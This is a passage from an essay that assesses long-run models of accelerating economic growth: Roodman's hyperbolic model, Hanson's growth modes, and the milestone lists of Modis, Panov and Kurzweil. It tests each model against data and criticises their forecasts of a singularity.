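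Changing the quantity being modeled has a larger effect. The same method applied to population alone gives almost the same B but a median date of 2175, because falling birth rates have already slowed population growth. For GWP per person, it gives 2028. But when the per-person model is started in 10,000 BCE, it typically explodes before 6500 BCE, so it fails to describe the past. Roodman never claimed that the equation suited income per person. However, because population growth is fading, rising income per person, which the model handles worst, would have to drive most of any future explosion.

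### How well the past fits

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, and actual gross world product stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. But the simulated histories vary enormously. In a smaller batch of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not by 5000 CE. A series can therefore stay near the middle of the range without fitting the model closely, and can depart from the model for centuries at a time.

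The departures are easier to see in growth rates. For each period, the table compares the actual average growth rate with the rates that Roodman's preferred estimates imply, given the size of the economy at the start and end of the period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Model at start | Model at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.16% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.20% |
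| 1000–1700 | 0.17% | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 1990–2010 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.0% | 7.1% |

Growth in the first millennium CE was far slower than the model predicts. In the model, without shocks, an economy the size of the one in Roodman's series for 1 CE would have reached infinity around 1120. Growth was well above the model's rate from the late nineteenth century to about 1970, and has fallen further and further below it since 1990. The actual rate hardly changed between 1970 and 2019, while the model's more than doubled.

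Roodman finds the same pattern with a stricter check, which fits the model only to data before a given date and compares the next observation with the model's prediction. Output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the range predicted from earlier data. The observations for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them include part of the industrial surge. Four observations since 1990 are all low. If the equation were right, highs and lows would be mixed at random, but a formal test on the preferred fit rejects that (p = 0.007). Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

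So the equation shows large economies growing faster than small ones over ten thousand years, but it does not capture when the changes came, which is a serious fault in a forecast that depends on timing.

### Why growth theory allows an explosion

Roodman argues that the equation has a basis in theory as well as fitting the data, because standard growth theory produces something very like it. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Twice as many workers with twice the equipment and skills would double output even with the old technology, and better technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples, from two units to six, and output rises ninefold. As in Kremer's model, growth speeds up because ideas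 don't have to be divided among their users.

The model that Robert Solow published in 1956, which economics students still learn, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates regardless of output. When Roodman lets output feed back into every input, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either takes off or shrinks. In one pair of simulations, the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills were 0.03117 in one run and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy barely grew for centuries and then exploded around 1800, while the second shrank.

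This argument puts the burden of proof on those who expect steady growth, but the evidence for steady growth still stands. Income per person in the United States kept growing at a steady pace even as population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Roodman grants that no theory explains this constancy as simply as shared ideas explain the long acceleration. But not knowing why growth has been steady is a poor reason to expect that to change soon.

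### What an infinite forecast could mean

Roodman regards infinite output as impossible and asks what the equation leaves out. For one thing, it models innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread instantly, while real inventions take years to reach everyone. These delays rule out infinite output, but output could still become enormous. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for that to happen.

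People's responses are missing too. The equation fixes the share of output that goes into each kind of investment, however strange the world becomes.

Natural resources make the largest difference. Roodman added them to the four-input simulated economy as a stock that renews itself by 0.1% a year and shrinks as output rises. At first the growing stock brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. Then the boom uses up resources faster than they can recover, and the same feedback that produced the explosion drives output down to zero.

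Roodman reads the forecast as a sign of instability. In his view, the human economy tends to move away from a steady path and could boom, collapse or do some mixture of the two. The resource simulation supports only the claim that these outcomes are possible. Roodman chose its depletion rate by hand instead of estimating it, and nobody in the simulation conserves resources as supplies run out. The simulation gives no odds of collapse to compare with the odds of explosion.

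### Was growth speeding up before industry?

A few months after Roodman's paper, the researcher Ben Garfinkel published the most detailed criticism of the historical evidence, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Garfinkel accepts that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution but finds "approximately nothing" to suggest that the rise continued an older trend. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an atlas published decades earlier. Roodman's series relies on the same atlas for those years, so the criticism applies to it too.

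Even if the early figures are accurate, they don't establish whether growth was accelerating. Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700 and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so growth before industrialization could have been steadily exponential. But the top of the range is close to Roodman's 0.55, so growth could also have accelerated fairly strongly.

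Garfinkel then looked at archaeological series that use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds as a rough guide to how many people lived in a region. Several show a burst of growth in one millennium rather than a steady speed-up, and the archaeologists link that burst to the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel gives a one-in-three chance that these data are close to useless for settling the question.

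His preferred alternative is a change of phase, in which farming societies had a low limit on growth and industrial ones escaped it. Before industry, almost all energy came from plants and animals, news travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, and there was hardly any organised research. One account he cites, by the economic historian Robert Allen, starts with a trade boom that made English wages unusually high. Because labour was costly and coal was cheap, English employers had reason to buy machines that would not have been worth buying elsewhere. If an account like this is right, population size explains little, and one escape from a limit on growth doesn't imply another.

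In a reply to Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to use, but pointed out that dropping them helps the acceleration model as much as it hurts it, because slow growth in those centuries is among the strongest evidence against continuous acceleration, as the first-millennium row in the table suggests. Christiano also calculated that if the world economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have meant 13,000-fold growth. No plausible estimate comes close to that, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period.

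This argument depends heavily on the estimate for 1 CE, as Christiano recognised. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.04% a year before 1 CE and 0.08% a year between then and 1500. If the estimate for 1 CE were 75% higher, which is within HYDE's margin for that date, both rates would be about 0.045% and there would be no acceleration before 1500. Garfinkel's doubts about the premodern evidence therefore seem justified, although the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that growth was steady.

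Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel had focused on Kremer's finding that B is about one, but any value above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel conceded the point, and explained that he had focused on one partly because it is far enough from zero for the radiocarbon data to provide at least weak evidence for telling the two apart. Roodman in turn conceded that growth may have risen in separate episodes, and took seriously the possibility that all of them are in the past. He added that even then the future couldn't be predicted confidently, since Robin Hanson's model, which isn't hyperbolic, also predicts another great speed-up.

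The two ended up closer than their starting points suggest. Garfinkel thought that if growth had jumped twice before, the chance of at least one more jump was above 50%. He based that estimate on a count of two events, and it doesn't cover when another jump would happen. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the ten thousand years as a whole but generous for the period before 1500.

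### Why a colleague discounted the forecast

In a report on whether growth could reach 30% a year, Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, asked how far to trust the model. He notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth that fast by 2043. Standard extrapolations put growth at 3% a year or less.

The main reason for caution is that acceleration appears to have stopped. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. The demographic transition offers a good explanation. For most of history, higher output led to more labour, capital and technology, but after the transition it no longer led to more labour. Roodman's equation can't represent this change because it includes only total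 output. In the equation, a dollar of GWP in 2019 stimulates growth as much as it would have when extra income still led to more children.

On this view, the old pattern returns only if something replaces the missing workers. Davidson considers advanced AI a serious candidate, so the forecast depends on a technology instead of on the size of the economy. Davidson estimated a probability of at least 10% that advanced AI would drive explosive growth this century. That is high by the standards of most economic forecasts but far below the near-certainty implied by Roodman's equation.

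### Growth since 2019

According to International Monetary Fund figures, world output shrank by about 3% in 2020, grew by more than 6% in 2021 and then grew by 3% to 4% a year through 2025. By 2025 the world economy was slightly less than 20% larger than in 2019. In the median path under Roodman's preferred estimates, it would have been more than 50% larger and growing at about 9% a year.

This gap doesn't refute the model, because the fitted shocks are so large. A rough calculation from Roodman's parameters puts the actual outcome near the 17th percentile, so about one in six simulated futures would have done as badly or worse. Six years that included a pandemic are a weak test on their own, but they carry more weight because they continue the shortfall that Roodman had already found in the observations since 1990.

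Slow growth also delays the predicted explosion. Restarting the same equation from 2025 output gives a median explosion year of about 2051. In Roodman's robustness checks, ending the preferred series in 2000 gives a median of 2031, so nineteen more years of data moved the predicted date sixteen years later. The same check with De Long's series gives 2022.

World output in 2037 will provide a clearer test. The straight line Roodman drew through the historical data reaches $500 trillion that year, almost seven times the output of 2019. If the economy keeps growing at 3% a year, output will be about $125 trillion.

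## Economic history as a sequence of ever faster growth modes

Roodman's smooth curve has long runs of errors, as it would if growth moved in steps, staying near one rate for a long time and then jumping to a higher one. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had developed a model of such growth two decades earlier. According to Open Philanthropy, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over so long a period.

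Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the past two million years into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The world economy grows at a steady exponential rate within each mode, and each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson revised the paper several times, and the figures below come mainly from the May 2000 version.

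### Fitting the modes

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, nearly all from De Long. For the period before 10,000 BCE, he replaced three old and speculative population figures with two newer ones, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

The simplest version of the model adds exponential terms together:

W = c₁2^(t/T₁) + c₂2^(t/T₂) + ...

Here W is world product, each T is a doubling time and each c sets the size of a term. A slow-growing term that starts large makes up nearly all of the total for a long time. A faster-growing term starts too small to notice but eventually overtakes it, and growth settles at the faster rate.

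Hanson needed a sum of four exponential terms for a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term is the largest from 1730 to 1903, but it matches no recognisable kind of economy. It seemed to be needed only because a plain sum can't produce a transition as gradual as the industrial revolution.

He therefore tried a formula that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

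W = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and a controls how abruptly the new mode replaces the old. When a is 1, W is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, W equals whichever mode is larger, so the switch is instant. The growth rate of W is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by x^a and y^a, and when a is close to zero those weights shift very slowly. With this formula, three modes were enough.

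| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of world product | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | (16) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150-fold | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140-fold | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The brain size row describes the largest animal brains, which Hanson included as the growth process before the human economy. He interpreted the values of a as evidence about how the modes interacted. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so it replaced hunting quickly. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

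The average error was 1.7% for the CES version and 1.8% for the plain sum. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's versions fit better partly because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has at most three. An error under 2% is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the ancient estimates, so it measures how closely the curve follows De Long's numbers, which may be far from the true ones. Roodman noted in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Hanson's fit also lacks a model of random errors, so the comparison isn't rigorous.

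The date of 2020 for industry puzzled the programmer Hal Finney (2000), who read an earlier draft that put it at 2019 and wondered whether farming could still be producing more than industry. The date marks only when the two modes have equal weight in the growth rate. The formula doesn't require farming to produce more than industry until then, because x and y aren't the outputs of two sectors. When x and y are equal and a is 0.094, total output is about 1,600 times either one. By the same formula, industry's weight takes over four centuries to rise from 10% to 90%, from about 1806 to 2234.

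Roodman points out that, strangely, every mode in the model has been growing since the time of our ape-like ancestors. In the plain sum, the 15-year term would have amounted to less than one person's subsistence income in 1400, and it is hard to say what it could have consisted of. Hanson mentions a more plausible mechanism, in which a new mode can't start until the economy reaches a certain size or density, but the equations don't include that threshold.

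### Forecasting the next mode

Hanson forecast a fourth mode by assuming that new modes resemble old ones in how much faster they grow than their predecessors and how many doublings they last. He divided industry's doubling time by a past speed-up to estimate the next mode's doubling time, and counted forward by a past number of doublings to estimate when it would begin. His forecasts changed a good deal between versions.

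| Version | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 announcement | 1 month to 4 years | within about 50 years |
| May 2000, plain sum | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
| May 2000, CES | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996 or 2072; by another count, 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
| October 2000 | days | within a century |

The announcement was a mailing-list message, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. Its range closely resembles that of the plain sum, which splits the industrial revolution into two modest speed-ups, about 15-fold and 4-fold. Speed-ups of those sizes would shorten a doubling time of 15 years to about one year and four years, respectively. The CES version treats the same history as a single 140-fold jump from a farming economy to one that doubles every 6.3 years, and another jump of that size would shorten the doubling time to about two weeks.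 So the choice between weeks and years depends on whether industry arrived in one step or two, which the fit can't settle. The change from weeks in May to days in October is mostly a change of wording, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days.

Hanson called the CES estimate "remarkably precise" because its three speed-ups are so similar. But the first compares growth in brain size with growth in the hunting economy, so only two of the three are between economic modes. The draft that Finney quoted still used the older prehistoric figures and had two modes before farming, with doubling times of 1.37 million and 130,000 years, a tenfold speed-up. If the speed-up after industry were the same size, the next mode would have a doubling time of about seven months.

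The predicted dates are weaker still. When Hanson counted how far each mode had raised world product above what earlier modes alone would have produced, the two economic precedents put the next transition in 1976 and 1996. When he instead counted the doublings of each mode's own term while it was dominant, the dates moved to 2067 and 2075. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published in the same month as the announcement, used an argument about the supply of investment capital to put a switch to fast growth later again, about a century and a half away.

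In May 2000, Hanson wrote that if the modes follow a pattern, it is "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change is likely within a century. A rough calculation supports a more cautious claim. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings, farming 7.6, and industry about ten so far. If a mode has the same chance of ending during every doubling, and we start with no view of what that chance is, there is roughly a 30% chance that industry ends within five more doublings, which is about a century at today's growth rate. Hanson came closer to this estimate in his October abstract, where he claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode might appear.

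If a new growth mode did appear, the change would be abrupt. In Hanson's illustration, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks has a barely noticeable effect in 2041, raising the growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Hanson suggested that computers replacing most human labour could cause such a change, and cited forecasts that a desktop machine would match the brain's raw computing power in the mid-2020s.

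### Growth since 2000

Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. World product in De Long's series grew 37-fold over that century. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, which is impressive even though Hanson had chosen four terms after seeing the whole series. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry around 2060.

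Growth since 2000 tests Hanson's model on data he could not have seen. In the CES version, the farming and industry modes have equal weight in 2020, so growth that year should be about 5.7%, halfway between farming's rate of almost zero and industry's 11.6%. By the same formula, growth should have risen from 5.1% in 2000 to 5.9% in 2026.

| | Plain sum | CES | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| World product in 2019, relative to 2000 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
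| World product in 2026, relative to 2000 | 3.3 | 4.0 | about 2.5 |
| Average growth per year, 2000–2026 | 4.6% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

The actual figure for 2026 assumes growth of about 3% this year. The comparison is also slightly unfair to Hanson, because official statistics and De Long's series measure different things. Finney noticed that De Long multiplied growth since 1800 by four to allow for better products, which adds about 0.7% a year over two centuries. With the same allowance, world product would have grown about 2.9-fold since 2000, well short of the CES forecast and somewhat short of the plain sum.

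The CES version also gets the direction of change wrong, since growth has not risen since 2000. The steady growth of recent decades fits the basic idea of a growth mode quite well, but not the claim that the industrial revolution is only half finished. If the industrial economy's true doubling time is closer to 20 years than to 6.3, it grew only about 45 times faster than the farming economy. The same method then gives a doubling time of one to five months for the next mode.

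### Hanson's later statements

Hanson kept to the original forecast for several years and presented it to general readers in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004). According to Saint-Andre's summary of the essay in *Phase Shifts* (2004), industry was still approaching a doubling time of about six years, and the next shift would begin in less than 70 years. That shift might come from copying human minds into computers.

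In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects the economy to shift "within a century or so" to doubling every month or faster, with the shift taking no more than five years. A reader objected that this was hardly a prediction, because most people who had heard it would be dead by 2130.

The post also proposes testing Hanson's model against archaeology. The model required growth to speed up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was almost at full speed 5,000 years ago. Many researchers had believed in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which would have been an extra mode. Hanson welcomed reports of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected, and of a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

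Those finds count against a sudden revolution, but they would be equally consistent with continuous acceleration. They are also in some tension with the 2000 fit, in which farming's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. The paper had called the arrival of farming sharp, whereas the post describes it as about as smooth as that of industry.

Others have made milder forecasts from the same three modes. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) extrapolates them only to double-digit annual growth, most likely caused by AI.

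### Sudden jumps or continuous acceleration

Paul Christiano made the case for continuous acceleration in *Hyperbolic growth* before he defended it against Garfinkel. After 1 CE, world output took about 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. If history is measured in doublings, about half of it falls within the rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though in calendar time the industrial revolution looks like a brief break between two steady periods.

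In his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano argued that three exponentials fit the years after 1500 terribly. Separate exponentials do fit the archaeological records of individual regions, but they differ between regions. He had also simulated continuous growth with random shocks and found that two unrelated curves spliced together often fitted the results well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of a jump.

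Garfinkel replied that a real transition needn't look like a sum of exponentials, especially for the whole world, because countries industrialised at different times. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised population after 1500, which may have been chance rather than part of a trend.

Christiano and Garfinkel came closest to agreeing about farming. Christiano accepted that growth could in principle have jumped there, because foraged food could hardly increase while farmed food could, so total growth would rise once farming supplied most of the food. For industry, he thought the many explanations historians give counted against a jump. If energy, schooling, transport and law all mattered and changed at different times, growth would have risen gradually. Garfinkel answered that historians generally think these changes happened within the same few centuries, often because one led to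 another.

The jump is hard to find in British figures. One set of estimates puts economic growth at about 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and 2% from then until the early twentieth century. At the earlier rate, output doubled in a little over a century, about eight times faster than in Hanson's farming mode, long before there were many factories.

In principle, forecasting could settle the dispute. One could fit both kinds of model to the data available at the start of each century, forecast the next hundred years, and score the probabilities each model gave to what happened. Two participants in an online exchange about Hanson's paper predicted the result of such a test, but neither ran it. The supporter of continuous acceleration guessed that a hyperbola with random shocks would score higher. The supporter of jumps conceded that it might, but expected a jump model to better predict whether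 growth was about to change sharply.

Hyperbolic models without shocks would not have predicted growth well. AI Impacts finds that extrapolating growth from about 1 to 500 CE gives infinite output between 1700 and 2000, while extrapolating growth from 500 to 1000 gives infinite output around 2100. Recent growth is also evidence against continuous acceleration. A reader of Christiano's post noted that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%, which seemed unprecedented.

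Roodman observes that a sequence of growth modes also ends in a singularity if each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and lasts about as many doublings. The two views differ more in how they explain the present. If growth accelerates continuously, fifty years without a speed-up are evidence that the process has weakened, whereas in Hanson's model such a period is normal in the middle of a mode and gives almost no indication of when the mode will end. Writing on Cold Takes, Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern in either timing or speed, though he finds Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess.

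## Lists of evolutionary and historical milestones

Hanson's model needs at least a rough estimate of the size of the economy at each date, but a milestone series needs only the dates. Its compiler lists major turning points, as Meyer did in 1947 with four dates, and measures the pace of change by the gaps between them. If one gap is 1,000 years and the next is 100, the pace has risen tenfold. Because the list requires no estimates of population or output, it can go back past the first humans to the origin of life, or even to the Big Bang.

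### Modis's 28 milestones

The most influential list is by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, a museum timeline, an article on the early universe, a list by the Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer, and Modis himself. His first attempt had used 20 milestones brainstormed with colleagues, and critics said the choice could be biased.

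The sources included different milestones. Modis sorted all the dates into intervals that grow longer towards the past, each chosen to hold one cluster of dates. The peaks of these clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones, beginning with the Big Bang. The last five were the Renaissance (about 1460), the industrial revolution (1775), modern physics with the car and the aeroplane (1900), nuclear energy with DNA and the transistor (1950), and the Internet with the sequencing of the human genome (1995).

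To get from dates to a growth curve, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important, which gives

complexity added = constant / years to the next milestone

This formula has no independent measure of complexity, so when Modis writes that complexity is growing, he means only that the gaps between milestones are getting shorter. About two billion years separate the origin of life from the next milestone, and 45 years separate the 1950 cluster from the Internet. By the formula, the 1950 cluster therefore added over 40 million times as much complexity as the origin of life.

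Modis fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the list, instead of its date, as the horizontal axis. The first curve was exponential per milestone, not per year. Each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, so in calendar time the curve is a hyperbola with a singularity in about 2026. By then, he wrote, people would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place". The second curve was bell-shaped, like the growth rate of a logistic curve. On that curve, the pace of change had peaked around 1990 and the gaps were about to lengthen.

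Modis preferred the bell shape, partly because the exponential seemed absurd and partly because the bell shape had a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the observed one if the curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right, so both fits are acceptable. Modis (2022) later wrote in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the two curves describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. The exponential predicts a gap of about 29 years after 1950, but the gap in the list is 45 years. A milestone around 1980, such as the personal computer, would have matched the exponential, and the Internet would then have arrived close to the date predicted for the next milestone. The added milestone would also have moved the singularity to about 2004. The other twelve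 sources hardly covered the twentieth century, so the dates that decide between the curves are mostly Modis's own.

### Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity"

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil brought milestone lists to a wide audience in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its "Countdown to Singularity" charts plot the time to the next event against the time before the present. One of them uses Modis's list without the Big Bang. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil cited as support for his law of accelerating returns and for a technological singularity in 2045.

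In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present and wrote that, on that reading, the singularity "should be right on our doorstep, not 40 years away". Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot isn't valid, and that a chart should show exponential growth on a linear time axis. The writer Kevin Kelly generalized Drum's objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, arguing that any log-log graph of this kind puts the singularity at time zero, which is the present.

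Drum and Kelly were right that because the chart's time axis counts back from the present, its straight line puts the singularity today, in whatever year someone draws it. Kurzweil (2006) answered in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that his singularity is a metaphor for the horizon around a black hole, which is difficult to see past, and doesn't refer to a point of infinity. That position is consistent, but it means the chart has no bearing on his predicted date of 2045.

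### Panov's list and Korotayev's equation

In November 2003 the Russian physicist Alexander Panov presented a similar list at a seminar in Moscow. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Panov calculated that each period was 2.67 times shorter than the last, and that the series converged on 2004.

Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of history at HSE University in Moscow, then analysed both lists by one method. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, divides one by each gap to get the pace, and searches for the final date that gives the best fit. For the Modis list, as Kurzweil used it, the result is

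y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. The equation implies roughly one milestone per 100,000 years at a date 200,000 years ago, one per thousand years in the first century CE, and one per century around 1830. On a logarithmic scale it accounts for 99.9% of the variation in pace (R² = 0.999), although it still misses a typical gap by about 20%. An exponential in calendar time manages an R² of only 0.28. For Panov's list the numerator is 1.886 and the date is 2027. In both cases the power of the time remaining is so close to 1 (1.003 and 1.01) that Korotayev drops it. He concludes that Kurzweil, who kept calling the pattern exponential, had drawn a hyperbola without recognising it.

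Korotayev had doubted both lists, and still objects to how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated events. The near-identical equations changed his mind because the two men hadn't known of each other's work and shared no sources. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both lists.

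Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion in the late 2020s. World population followed a hyperbola with almost the same singularity date until the early 1970s, when its growth began to slow, decades before that date. He interprets the milestone date in the same way, as a turning point after which change slows in the long run, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, an article from the same "big history" school, also predicts that the hyperbolic trend will end, as it did for population.

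This reading may be right, but it comes from the population record. Korotayev's fit to the milestones includes no slowdown. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, also point out that the two cases differ mathematically. Population itself followed a hyperbola, whereas with milestones only the rate does, and their running total rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of the time remaining until the singularity.

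In an appendix, Korotayev describes the same difference and tries to connect the two cases with a calculation by Alexey Fomin. World population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to the factor by which the gaps shrink. A population on this hyperbola always grows by the same factor as the time remaining shrinks, so the similarity isn't a separate discovery.

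### Why such a list gives a hyperbola

The close fit also has an explanation that requires no history. Suppose someone picks a final date and writes down a series of earlier dates, each of which halves the time remaining. A date 10,000 years before the end is followed by a gap of 5,000 years, and a date 100 years before the end by a gap of 50. The pace is always two divided by the time remaining. With 2029 as the final date,

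y = 2/(2029 − t)

which is Korotayev's equation to within 3%.

Halving isn't essential. If each step divides the time remaining by g, the pace is

y = (g/(g − 1))/(t* − t)

where t* is the final date. *Scale relativity and fractal space-time* (2008) puts the condition in its simplest form: the logarithm of the time remaining falls by the same amount, log g, at every event. Dates that are evenly spaced on that scale give a perfect hyperbola, whatever caused the events and even if the compiler made them up. The power is always 1. The numerator depends only on how densely the events cover the scale, and it is 2 when g is 2 and 1.5 when g is 3. The similar powers and numerators that impressed Korotayev are therefore what one should expect from any two evenly spread lists of roughly this length.

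The spacing doesn't even have to be regular. If the same number of dates fell at random along the logarithmic scale, a hyperbola would still account for about 96% of the variation on average, because the irregularity of random gaps is small compared with the change in pace across these lists, which is a factor of about a hundred million. So the fit is informative only to the extent that it exceeds 96%.

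Real events seem more regular than random ones, but the compilers may have introduced that regularity. Modis chose his intervals so that each contained one cluster, which almost guarantees even spacing. One of his sources, Sagan, had compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, and Modis suspected that Sagan sometimes listed events to suit the calendar's divisions. Panov didn't sort dates into intervals, but anyone choosing major turning points will probably avoid picking two that are close together.

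The exponential's poor score is equally uninformative, because an exponential would fail on every list of this kind. With one fixed growth rate over ten billion years, it can't produce gaps of both six billion years and 45 years at anything like the right dates.

The final date depends almost entirely on the last few entries, because moving it by a century changes the time remaining at the invention of agriculture by only about 1%. When each gap is half the one before, the final date is the last entry plus the last gap, which for Modis's list is 1995 plus 45, or 2040. Fitting the whole list gives 2029 instead. Panov's list ends in 1991 after a gap of 41 years, so the two lists were likely to give similar dates. The choice of method matters more than the choice of list, since Panov calculated 2004 and Korotayev 2027 from the same events.

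Even so, the hyperbola could describe something real if there were a reason for the even spacing. Bellina and colleagues suggest a reason with a model in which new things arise by combining existing ones, so each addition makes further additions easier. When they fit the model to the two lists, each milestone raises the rate of new milestones by 67% for Modis's list and 84% for Panov's. Solving the model's equation gives the required hyperbola in the rate.

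They also show that the singularity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. If time moves in steps, the number of milestones grows explosively but is finite at every date. It is plausible that technological inventions combine, but harder to see how milestones would combine in a series that runs from the first flowering plants to the fall of Rome. The percentages also come from the same lists that the model is supposed to explain.

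### The memory objection

How people remember the past might also explain why dates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale that counts back from roughly now. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber observes that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to converge to zero within a few decades. He asks whether this is just a by-product of how people allocate memory. If people list about as many events from the last ten years as from the ninety before them, and as many again from the nine hundred before that, events will appear to accelerate hyperbolically toward the present, whichever century the list is written in.

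*Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* adds that the fossil and cultural records are better for recent periods, which would exaggerate the speed-up, and that there are now more people to invent things. The second effect is real, but it would make the milestones another sign of population growth instead of evidence for a wider law.

Boyer's list shows how much a list of milestones depends on its compiler. As a biochemist, he included eleven milestones between 4.0 and 2.1 billion years ago, such as the first use of oxygen by living cells, while the canonical list has two in that period. He included none between the early land plants of 400 million years ago and the first humans, where the canonical list has six. With the dates Modis assigned, Boyer's gaps average about 190 million years in the early period, followed by gaps of 1.4 billion, 300 million and nearly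 400 million years. On that list, the pace of change fell sharply for most of the history of life. The acceleration in the canonical list appeared after Modis pooled this list with others and sorted the dates into his intervals.

Modis has raised the memory objection himself. In a 2012 passage reprinted in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he recalls a woman telling him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years, and whether there might be "no acceleration at all". In 2025 he answers that the most important events are likely to survive in memory. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important.

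Merging distant events may be a greater danger than forgetting them. The Renaissance milestone in Modis's first list combines the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method. Printing in Europe began in the 1450s and Galileo did his main work after 1600, so this entry covers more time than passed between the first aeroplanes and the Internet. If Modis had split it as finely as the twentieth century, the pace of change around 1500 would look much closer to today's.

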